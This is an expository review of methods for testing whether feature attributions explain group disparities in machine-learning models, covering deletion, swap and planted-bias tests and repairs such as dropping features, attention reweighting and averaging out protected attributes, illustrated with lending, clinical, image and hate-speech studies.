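An auditor who has traced a gap to particular features needs a way to check the answer. Researchers use four main tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked features and record the change in predictions | The model uses those features |
| Delete them and record the change in the gap | The current model's gap depends on those features |
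| Swap the group, such as "he" for "she", and record the change in predictions | The model responds directly to group membership |
| Plant a known bias and see whether the attributions find it | The method can find that kind of bias |

Many evaluations of explanation methods do not address unfairness. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025), for example, compares methods on Adult, COMPAS and LendingClub data, but scores them on fidelity, sparsity and robustness, not on whether they identify the source of a disparity.

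### Deleting features

The first test, which Papanikou and colleagues used, shows that a model relies on a feature, not that the feature affects the groups differently.

The lender's original rule scores applicants as 0.02 × income + 0.1 × years employed. Suppose everyone in group A has an income of 60, everyone in group B has an income of 50, and each group has equal numbers of applicants with 1, 3, 5 and 7 years of employment. The lender approves applicants who score above 1.55. The table shows what happens when an auditor replaces everyone's value for one feature with the overall average.

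| Feature set to its average | Average size of the change in a person's score | Gap in scores | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Years employed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Deleting employment changes the predictions twice as much as deleting income, so the first test ranks employment higher. But employment has the same distribution in both groups, and income produces the whole score gap.

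A feature can also have little effect on predictions even when the gap between groups is large. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a fairness-debugging tool that trained a neural network on the Adult dataset. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 means equal rates. The paper suggests that race influences the predictions through correlated proxies. Deleting race from the inputs would probably change few predictions, so an auditor who checked only for those changes would have no reason to look further.

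The second test records the gap, but the result can be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. Deleting employment raises the gap in approval rates from 0.25 to 1, because everyone in group A then scores 1.6 and everyone in group B scores 1.4. Differences in employment had lifted some of group B over the cutoff and kept some of group A below it. The coefficient test that Ghosh and colleagues used for FairXplainer has a similar problem with fixed cutoffs. An auditor who also records the gap in scores can see that employment did not create the gap.

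*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports a version of the second test on images. The researchers located image regions linked to a protected attribute, then weakened their influence when the model made predictions. This could improve accuracy in the group where the model did worst. That is better evidence about unfairness than a drop in predicted probability, because the researchers measured an outcome for a group.

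### An early comparison on hospital records

Deleting features can create inputs unlike any in the training data, so a prediction may change only because the input is unusual. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by retraining the model after each deletion. Their models used the first 24 hours of records from 43,005 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital to predict whether the patient would die there. For each attribution method, they took the 10% of each patient's values that the method ranked most important, replaced them with averages, retrained the model and measured its performance. They repeated this for 20% and so on up to 100% to see how fast performance fell, since a better ranking makes it fall faster.

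They also compared the importance of five protected attributes (age, ethnicity, gender, marital status and insurance type) with a measure of fairness, the lowest AUC among each attribute's subgroups. AUC here is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. They expected more important attributes to have a lower minimum AUC.

The table shows the area under the performance curve in the deletion test, where lower is better, for four of their models.

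| Method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM | Importance followed the lowest subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 | No |
| DeepLift | 0.575 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.542 | Yes |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.569 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.554 | Yes |
| Random ranking | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 | |

ArchDetect, which changes one feature at a time from zero to the patient's value, had by far the best results in the deletion test. But only DeepLift and DeepLiftShap, which compare the activity of a network's neurons with their activity at a baseline, showed the expected relationship with fairness, and on one model they ranked features about as well as chance. IG's results may understate what it can do because its baselines were random values between 0 and 1, while ArchDetect's were zeros. Haug and colleagues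 found that a uniform baseline, which is similar to IG's, was often little better than a random benchmark.

The fairness result is weak evidence for DeepLift too. Each model has only five data points, one per attribute, and Meng and colleagues tried many methods and three fairness measures. Death rates could also explain the pattern. Subgroups with higher death rates had lower AUCs (correlation −0.92), and dividing patients by age produces subgroups with very different death rates. Age could therefore have a low minimum AUC no matter how much the model used it.

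### Swapping the group

The third test changes the group and leaves everything else the same. In text, a researcher replaces the words that identify a group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, define the individual unfairness of a prediction as

|f(x) − average of f over the versions of x that mention other groups|

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.70 probability of being toxic. If the probability is 0.50 when the comment mentions Christians and 0.40 when it mentions Jews, the individual unfairness is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25.

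This shows that the model responds to the group itself, which neither deletion test does. But individual unfairness can exist without a group gap, and a group gap without individual unfairness. Under the lender's income-only rule, swapping an applicant's group changes nothing, so individual unfairness is zero even though the score gap is 0.4. A different model might add 0.1 to the scores of half the comments about women and subtract 0.1 from the other half. Its individual unfairness would average 0.1, but the swaps would show no overall advantage for either sex.

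### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also create a group disparity whose source they know. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* calls an auditing method "accountable" if it identifies the features that contribute to the planted discrimination. In a simulation like the one by Mougan and colleagues, all three features matter equally for predictions but only one correlates with group membership, so a method passes only if it finds the source of the disparity.

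For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built text datasets in which they knew which words revealed gender. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, and in the other only those referring to the grammatical subject. They then trained versions of the language model BERT to identify the gender and measured the share of the attribution that fell on the changed words. If a sentence has two such words and one gets 0.9 of the attribution, the score is 0.9 even if the other gets nothing, because a model may need only one of them to identify the gender.

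Integrated Gradients consistently did better than the others on the BERT models, and LIME and Gradient SHAP also did well. But none of the attribution methods matched a simple baseline that ignored the model and used the covariance between each word and the label. When only the subject's gender changed, most methods put less than a quarter of the attribution on the correct words.

An accurate attribution can still score low. In one example, a version of BERT gave a high attribution to the name "Bella". If BERT had learned from its earlier training to associate that name with women, an accurate attribution would highlight it and lose points. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they judge attributions against the data, not the model. Scores rose when they retrained the part of BERT that represents individual words, and were generally highest for a small model trained only on the balanced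 sentences. Both results suggest associations from BERT's earlier training lowered the scores. The benchmark's task is also to predict gender, so it measures whether attributions find gendered words, not whether they explain a gap between groups in some other decision.

Sometimes the attribution method itself is biased towards certain words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared methods on the same trained models and found that they differed in which words and positions they tended to score highly. Because the models were the same, at least some of the methods must introduce bias themselves.

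In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether celebrities in photographs were smiling, with wearing a necktie standing in for a protected attribute. To plant a bias, they removed photographs from the training data until neckties and smiles had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 0.8. They then tested the models on data without that correlation. The gap in error rates between people with and without neckties was larger when the correlation in the training data was stronger.

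They then applied several methods for reducing the bias and compared the attribution maps from before and after. Methods that changed the model's internal workings usually narrowed the gap and moved attribution away from the necktie area. The results were similar for IG and another attribution method, and for hats instead of neckties. Adjusting the decision threshold did not change the maps, because the attributions are computed from the model's scores, which don't depend on the threshold.

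Achara et al. (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tested for planted bias in brain scans, where nobody can see the protected attribute. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one model to diagnose Alzheimer's disease on baseline data, a second on data with a planted link between diagnosis and a protected attribute, and a third to predict the attribute.
2. Rank the regions of the brain by attribution for each model.
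3. Subtract the baseline model's ranks from those of the other two.
4. Correlate the two sets of differences.

A high correlation means that the biased training made the diagnosis model rely more on the regions that reveal the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning* extends the approach to chest X-rays and photographs and reports that the correlations reflect how much a model relies on the shortcut. Outside auditors rarely have the baseline model needed for this comparison.

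### Detecting biased predictions in hate-speech models

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attributions track unfairness in language models. They examined bias by race, gender and religion in two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They trained two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify comments as toxic or not. Three text-generating decoders, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, answered yes or no to a prompt.

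They calculated attributions with 16 variants of 11 methods. For each comment, they took the attribution with the largest absolute value among the words that identify a group and called it the sensitive-token reliance. They correlated this number with individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. It also shows comprehensiveness, which is the fall in predicted probability after deleting the top-ranked words.

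| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 12.33 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
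| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |

Occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in the output, did best on BERT, while the L2 variants of gradient-based methods did best on Qwen3-4B. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and gradient-based methods give each number its own attribution. The variants combine these attributions into one score per word in different ways. The mean variant averages them, so positive and negative values can cancel. The L2 variant squares them, adds them up and takes the square root, which discards the signs.

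The L2 form of IG detected biased predictions fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.25. The mean form reached 0.45 on BERT but only 0.04 on Qwen3-4B. The mean form is IG's usual total for a word divided by a constant, so completeness still holds after rescaling. The L2 form does not satisfy completeness, so it cannot divide a disparity among features even though it detects unfair predictions better.

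Deletion test scores did not predict which methods would track unfairness well. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but a lower correlation with unfairness than any of the L2 variants. Occlusion with absolute values had almost the lowest comprehensiveness but the highest correlation. Wang and colleagues advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its deletion scores.

Occlusion also has a built-in advantage, because removing "Muslim" is similar to replacing it with "Christian". Researchers need a list of group words to calculate the reliance score, so they could usually swap the words instead, which takes one extra model run for each alternative group. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment, while IG took 1.8 seconds and about 102 gigabytes of memory. Attributions are more useful when suitable replacements are hard to write. Gender-bias detection was almost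 as good with a list of only five pronouns as with the full list of 222 words per gender.

In a small study with 48 comments, people saw an explanation of each prediction and then rated how much the prediction appeared to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion with absolute values, 0.40 for attention, 0.25 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 for the mean form of a simpler gradient method. The study did not include IG.

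### Choosing the fairest model

A developer might hope to use attributions to choose the model that relies least on group words. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each encoder and four of each decoder, most of which had been treated to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average sensitive-token reliance on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared the ranking with individual unfairness on a separate test set.

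No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set. For the decoders, the direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the treatments changed the attributions as well as the models' behaviour, which would make reliance scores comparable within one model but not between models. They recommend against choosing models by their reliance scores.

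These results concern individual unfairness, the study's main measure for detection and selection. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict group disparities across models. They used the difference between groups in average reliance to predict the gap in accuracy, and the same difference among positive or negative predictions to predict the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. None of these differences predicted the gaps better than chance.

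The group disparities that the researchers measured directly on the validation set failed too, so the attributions' failure is as much evidence that these gaps were hard to estimate as it is evidence against the attributions. The gap in accuracy between comments about Black and white people ranged from 0 to 3.1 percentage points across the seven versions of BERT. Even with 500 comments per group, the standard error of such a gap would be about 2.6 points. All the versions classified the same comments, so some of this error would cancel when ranking them, but a fair test of attributions would need larger samples or larger differences between the models.

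### Reducing reliance during training

Wang and colleagues also used attributions as a training signal. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + α × average reliance on group words

A larger α penalizes the model more for relying on those words. The value of α was chosen to balance accuracy against one fairness measure at a time. Across models and datasets, the penalties most reliably reduced gaps in false negative rates, often with little loss of accuracy. Attention and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness.

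IG took so much compute in training that they tried it only for racial bias in BERT. The table converts their fairness scores back to gaps, in percentage points. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute attributions, and the L2 penalty is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Measure | Ordinary training | IG with L1 penalty | IG with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
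| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The IG penalty greatly reduced the largest gap and slightly reduced individual unfairness. But it widened the other two gaps, even though each figure comes from a model chosen to do well on that measure. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. A developer using this penalty would have to check every gap that mattered, because lower reliance on group words did not reduce all of them.

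Training a model to have low attributions could also hide bias from later audits. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with these penalties. Occlusion and every L2 variant except IG's still detected biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much less effective, especially when the training had penalised attention itself. IG, including its L2 variant, became somewhat less effective when the penalty used gradients. An auditor who suspects that a developer has trained against one attribution method should use a different one, or make the swap directly.

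### Asking a language model to judge

Wang and colleagues compared attributions with judgments by two language models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models judged Qwen3-4B's predictions for 4,000 comments that mentioned race. In one version, the judge labeled each prediction as influenced by bias or not. In the other, it listed the words it judged most influential, and the researchers flagged the comment if the list included a racial term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the comments with the highest L2 gradient reliance. Unfairness is in percentage points.

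| Method | Comments flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judges bias | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B lists five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B lists five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| L2 gradient reliance | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, the ones it flagged were much less unfair than the rest. The larger model did better, but neither separated fair from unfair predictions as well as the gradients did. Some of the gradients' success may come from the model's confidence, because a probability already close to 0 or 1 tends to have a small gradient and to change little when a group word is swapped. Both judges are 2025 models, so the comparison does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

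### Models that reason before answering

Wang and colleagues excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering. They found that attributions for such models fell mainly on the intermediate reasoning instead of the original text. If a model reads an applicant's name, writes that the applicant's debts are worrying and then refuses the loan, the attribution may go to the sentence about debts even if the name prompted that sentence.

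Newer methods try to trace influence back through the model's reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows the prompt's influence through each piece of text the model generates. To test the method, the researchers removed sentences from the prompt in order of attribution and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. On two question-answering datasets, the method beat the simpler alternative in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly combines direct and indirect influence for models that read both images and text, and reports more faithful attributions on six visual reasoning benchmarks. Neither evaluation concerns bias, so it is still unclear whether these attributions track unfairness.

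Swapping works on reasoning models without any attribution. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated it for seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes characteristics that might affect decisions.
2. For each characteristic, it writes two versions of an application, one with the characteristic and one without.
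3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test compares the number of decisions that change in each direction.
4. Another language model checks whether the tested model gave the characteristic as a reason. The method reports only characteristics that the model cited in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in the same task, usually without citing gender. The test compares the two directions of change, so it measures a net advantage, unlike individual unfairness, which counts changes in both directions.

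Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour 20 characteristics, either secretly or openly. Their method found 34 of the 40 secret biases, with the right direction each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It can find only characteristics that the first language model generates, and the researchers had to discard 42% of the candidates because rewriting the applications also changed something else. About a third of the effects the method reported on the real tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

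The method also detected effects of characteristics that could act as proxies. For example, Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often. To calculate how much such a characteristic contributes to a gap between groups, an auditor also needs to know how common it is in each group. If 60% of group A's applications and 40% of group B's were formal, and the effect were the same in both groups, tone would contribute 0.2 × 4.4, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the gap in approval rates.

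## Removing or reweighting the features that were flagged

After an auditor ranks the features by their contribution to a gap, the simplest repair is to delete the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model, and measure the new gap and accuracy. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that many US lenders do this with logistic regressions that have few inputs. The method is much less reliable for models with hundreds of inputs.

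### Why dropping a feature can fail

After retraining, other features can take over from the deleted one, as marital status and relationship did when researchers deleted sex from Adult. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give an example that makes it possible to calculate the effect. Loan clerks set interest rates by the rule

rate = base rate − x₁ − z

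where x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z codes race, with a positive value for white applicants. The clerks ignore x₂, a score for the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, but it has a correlation of r with race. If the variables are standardised and salary is unrelated to the other two, a model trained on these rates without race learns

rate = base rate − x₁ − r·x₂

Suppose the groups are equal in size and z is 1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else. Under the clerks' rule, non-white applicants pay 2 more on average. The average of x₂ is r in one group and −r in the other, so the retrained model has a gap of r × 2r = 2r². With a correlation of 0.8, the gap is 1.28, or 64% of the original. All of it comes from the neighbourhood score, which had no influence on the clerks.

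Dropping a feature can also change how the model uses the remaining ones. Suppose a model scores applicants by their predicted probability of repaying a loan, and applicants repay unless they have both high debt and low income. The groups are equal in size, and half of each has high debt. Only income differs between them, so an auditor flags it.

| Applicants | Share of group A | Share of group B | Score with income | Score without income |
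|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, high income | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| High debt, high income | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.75 |
| High debt, low income | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0.75 |

If the lender approves scores above 0.8, the original model approves everyone in group A and 75% of group B. Without income, the model cannot distinguish people with high debt who will repay from those who will default, so it gives them all a score of 0.75, and the lender approves half of each group. This closes the gap, but only because the lender now refuses many people who would have repaid, including a third of the creditworthy applicants in group B. Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 would also close the gap, but the lender would then approve the quarter of group B that will default.

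### Naming the drivers of a lending disparity

The study by Blattner and colleagues is the most detailed test of this kind of repair on credit data. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran it with researchers at Stanford. They used records from one of the three national US credit bureaus on people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether a person would seriously default on a credit card or go bankrupt within two years of opening the account. The inputs included missed payments, balances and recent credit applications. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations. They then compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants. In the test data, 22% of the minority group defaulted, compared with 13% of the majority.

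The researchers built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used all 652. Companies contributed six more models. The main measure of disparity was the adverse impact ratio, the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. Lenders often treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable ratio. With cutoffs set for a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants, the researchers' four models had ratios between 0.66 and 0.81.

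Seven companies that sell AI tools took part in the study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of them and the researchers supplied 11 tools for naming the ten main drivers of each model's disparity. Six tools used SHAP. Two of these compared the groups' average SHAP values, which is Lundberg's method, and the other four combined a feature's SHAP importance with its relationship to group membership. Two open-source tools did the same with LIME or permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when an analyst shuffles a feature's values. The last three did not measure a feature's importance to the model. Two of them altered or removed extreme values of one feature at a time and recalculated the disparity, and the third looked for the features that best predicted group membership.

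To test fidelity, the researchers resampled the applicants until a named driver had about the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the adverse impact ratio. They repeated this with randomly chosen features for comparison. The table shows the average increase in the ratio and how often the named drivers did better than the random features.

| Tools | One driver: increase | One driver: beat random | Three drivers: increase | Three drivers: beat random |
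|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six using SHAP | 0.17 | 98% | 0.28 | 83% |
| Two using LIME or permutation importance | 0.17 | 88% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Three without feature importance | 0.06 | 19% | 0.18 | 38% |

Whether a tool measured feature importance mattered more than how it did so. However, equalising random features sometimes raised the ratio nearly as much as equalising the features named as drivers. In the logistic regression, equalising three named features raised the ratio by 0.33, and equalising three random ones raised it by 0.25. In XGBoost, the increases were 0.24 and 0.10.

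Resampling also changes every feature that correlates with the driver. If the researchers add applicants with bankruptcies to the majority group, they also add people with other signs of financial trouble. So in a second test, they changed only the ten named drivers, in the direction expected to help the minority group. For the logistic regression, this raised the average ratio from 0.57 to 0.84. For XGBoost, it lowered the ratio from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4% of the sets of drivers improved it. A second measure, the difference in average predictions divided by their standard deviation, improved slightly for XGBoost, from 0.57 to 0.51. The named drivers therefore indicated groups of related features that differed between applicants, but changing those drivers alone did not reliably narrow the gap in approvals.

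### How far the tools agreed

The next table shows how many of their ten drivers two tools shared on average. For the last column, the researchers counted two features as the same if they held the same type of information, such as loan balances or serious delinquencies.

| Tools compared | Models with 44 features | Models with 652 features | 652 features, grouped by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with high fidelity | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
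| Five with medium fidelity | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Three with low fidelity | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| All six using SHAP | 5.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Two SHAP-based tools applied to the same large model typically had only about two of their ten drivers in common. A lender that deleted the flagged features could therefore end up with quite different models depending on the tool. Some of this difference is harmless, because two tools may flag different measures of the same thing, such as balances on all loans and balances on store cards. But even after features were grouped by type, the SHAP-based tools still differed on most of their drivers.

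The drivers also varied from model to model. On average, only 3.6 of the ten drivers were the same when the same tool was applied to XGBoost and the larger neural network, although both models had learned the same task from the same data.

### Dropping the drivers compared with automated searches

In the second part of the study, five companies and the researchers tried to produce models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. Two companies recommended deleting features linked to the disparity. Another recommended giving different weights to the training records, so that defaults in the minority group counted for less. The other three approaches searched for better models automatically:

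- The researchers' own method added the disparity to the quantity that training minimises, in the form prediction error + λ × disparity. Repeating the training with different values of λ produced a range of models.
- A company combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to infer group membership and the main model learns to prevent it.
- Another company tried many combinations of features and training settings, then compared the resulting models' accuracy and disparities. It did not use race to build the models.

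For XGBoost, the better of the two feature-dropping approaches reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate. The other lowered accuracy without reducing the disparity. Reweighting the records changed almost nothing, possibly because the company supplied only four distinct weights.

All three automated searches found models with smaller disparities. The table shows the fairest model from each search when the lender approves applicants with a predicted default risk below 20%. The original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

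| Search | Minority approvals | Majority approvals | Minority false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +2 | +7 |
| B | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| C | +20 | +8 | +16 |

False approvals are loans to people who later default, so these gains harmed borrowers as well as lenders. The automated searches generally raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.1 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025, from around 0.87. The AUC here measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk.

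Dropping features sometimes appeared to work for the logistic regression, but the researchers had replaced the deleted features with others from the full set of 652, which may explain the improvement. Three attempts to drop features from the companies' own models also lowered accuracy without consistently reducing disparities. One greatly raised the adverse impact ratio at the 20% cutoff but did not improve the difference in average predictions.

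Equalising a driver between the groups also equalises the features related to it, so the disparity shrinks. Deleting the driver leaves those related features in the data, and with hundreds available, a retrained model can recover much of the same information from them. An automated search measures the disparity of the whole model, including any increase caused by the features the model relies on instead.

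The alternative models found by the automated searches also had smaller disparities than the originals on new data, although disparities increased for all the models. For this test, the researchers drew more applicants from areas with large Black and Hispanic populations, which widened the difference in default rates from 9 to 15 percentage points. When companies searched again on this data without information about race, they lost another 1 to 2 points of AUC to reach the same level of fairness.

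The study does not rule out that deleting features can work. Only two companies recommended it for the main models, and the credit bureau concealed the names of some features, so the companies could not fully apply their knowledge of lending. Lenders had also not put the models through their usual reviews, so the models may have had larger disparities than those in use. No automated method was best on every measure, and Blattner and colleagues suspect that each did best on the measure it was designed to improve.

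### Reducing a feature's attention weight

Retraining is what allows other features to take over, so one alternative is to reduce a feature's influence in the model that already exists. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, do this with a neural network that gives each feature an explicit weight. The network represents each feature's value as a list of numbers, arranged as the columns of a matrix E, and calculates

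α = softmax(wᵀ tanh(E))

r = tanh(Eαᵀ)

The network learns the vector w during training. The softmax function turns the features' scores into positive weights α that add up to 1. The remaining layers make their prediction from r, a combination of the features weighted by α.

To measure a feature's effect on the gap, Mehrabi and colleagues set its weight to zero for everyone and calculate

effect of feature k = original gap − gap without feature k

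A positive effect means the feature widens the gap. The method then multiplies the weights of all such features by a number d between 0 and 1, where 0 removes them. The developer can try several values of d and choose a balance between accuracy and fairness without retraining the model.

One test of the attributions used simulated data in which a proxy matched group membership for 90% of people. The outcome was favourable for 70% of people with a proxy value of 1 and 30% of those with a value of 0. Setting the proxy's weight to zero greatly reduced both the gap between groups and the model's accuracy, while removing group membership itself made little difference.

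In this example, retraining can also reduce accuracy and widen the disparity. A model that follows the proxy is right 70% of the time and has a demographic parity difference of 0.8. If a developer deletes the proxy but keeps group membership as an input, the best retrained model follows group membership, which lowers accuracy to 66% and raises the difference to 1.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared their method with several others on Adult and on patient records, where the protected attribute was age. It was competitive overall, but they acknowledge that it did not achieve the best balance of accuracy and demographic parity on Adult. This may be partly because it reduces the weight of every feature that widens the gap, however useful it is for prediction. In an earlier version of the paper, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) suggest removing such a feature only if it adds little accuracy.

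They also trained a model to tell nurses from dentists using short biographies. The table compares reducing the model's attention to gendered words with masking those words and retraining. The gaps are differences between women's and men's true positive rates.

| Method | Gap for dentists | Gap for nurses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.047 | 0.191 | 95.8% |
| Masking gendered words and retraining | 0.038 | 0.062 | 94.6% |
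| Reducing attention without retraining | 0.020 | 0.025 | 95.1% |

The attention method left the smallest gaps. The difference in accuracy between the two repairs is within the variation between runs. The retrained model may have learned to use other words associated with gender. The gendered words came from an existing list, not from the attributions, so the experiment tests the repair but not whether the method can find the right features.

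### Averaging out the protected attribute

Grabowicz and colleagues take the opposite approach to withholding race or sex from the model. They include the protected attribute in training so that the model does not need a proxy for it, then remove its influence from the predictions:

1. Train a model f(x, z) on the ordinary features x and the protected attribute z.
2. For each person, calculate the prediction for every possible value of z, keeping x the same.
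3. Average these predictions, weighting each value of z by its share of the population.

The corrected prediction is

f*(x) = Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

with the sum running over the values of z. Each person's own group no longer affects the result, and the lender does not need to know it when making a decision. In the interest-rate example, z averages zero, so the corrected rule is base rate − x₁. The neighbourhood score has no influence, as in the clerks' original rule, and the gap disappears.

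The gap disappears there only because salary is unrelated to race. If the lender in the original loan example adds a bonus of 0.2 for group A, averaging gives everyone a bonus of 0.1. The score gap then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which is the part due to income and employment.

In simulations, Grabowicz and colleagues increased the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute. As it grew, a model trained without the attribute relied increasingly on that feature, while the averaged model's reliance stayed close to the full model's. The averaged model also had a smaller demographic parity difference. In another simulation, neither that feature nor the protected attribute affected the outcome. As their correlation grew, some methods that enforced fairness criteria still began to use the feature, but the averaged model did not.

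They also compared the methods on Adult, German Credit and a version of COMPAS that they had made more racially biased by removing 500 African Americans who did not reoffend. Most of the other methods achieved a smaller demographic parity difference than averaging, but they were less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants to equalise decisions across groups or only to stop the model from using group membership, directly or through substitutes.

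Averaging works only if the model can separate the effect of the protected attribute from the effects of its proxies in the training data. If neighbourhood revealed race perfectly, a model could assign the effect of the clerks' discrimination to either one and make the same predictions. Averaging would not remove any part assigned to neighbourhood. Grabowicz and colleagues tested only logistic regressions, so it is unclear how well the method works with more complex models. The method also raises a legal concern in lending. Blattner and colleagues report that some lenders avoid methods that use protected attributes in case regulators treat this as disparate treatment.

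### LimeOut

LimeOut, a method from Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), uses LIME explanations to check whether sensitive features are among the most important to a model. If they are, it trains a separate model with each of these features removed, plus one with all of them removed, and averages the predictions of these new models. The ensemble relied less on the sensitive features, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

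The ensemble does not eliminate that reliance. If LimeOut flags sex and marital status, it trains three models, and the one that leaves out only marital status still uses sex. If the models are linear and the features are independent, sex keeps a third of its original weight in the ensemble. With k flagged features, each keeps a share of (k − 1)/(k + 1), so with five flagged features each keeps two-thirds. If the features are correlated, each model can also use the remaining features as substitutes for those removed. LimeOut was tested mainly on whether sensitive features became less important in the explanations, which does not show that the gap between groups narrowed.

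### When a flagged feature should stay

Some highly ranked features narrow the gap. The two tools in the FinRegLab study that compared average SHAP values ranked features by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction. In the earlier loan example with opposing features, income and employment would rank equally high, but a lender that removed employment without retraining would create a gap of 0.2 in favour of group A.

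Mehrabi and colleagues found a similar case in another simulation, where one feature strongly predicted the outcome and was unrelated to group membership. Removing it lowered accuracy and widened the gap, because the model then relied more on group membership. A developer should therefore check the sign of a feature's contribution before removing it.

A feature that widens the gap may also have a legitimate purpose. Default rates differed between the groups in the credit data, so an accurate model had to use some features that also differed between them. In US disparate-impact cases, a lender can defend such a feature by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, unless the challenger can point to a less discriminatory alternative. Sometimes the alternative is a different form of the same information. For example, lenders often use the ratio of debt to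 income instead of income alone.

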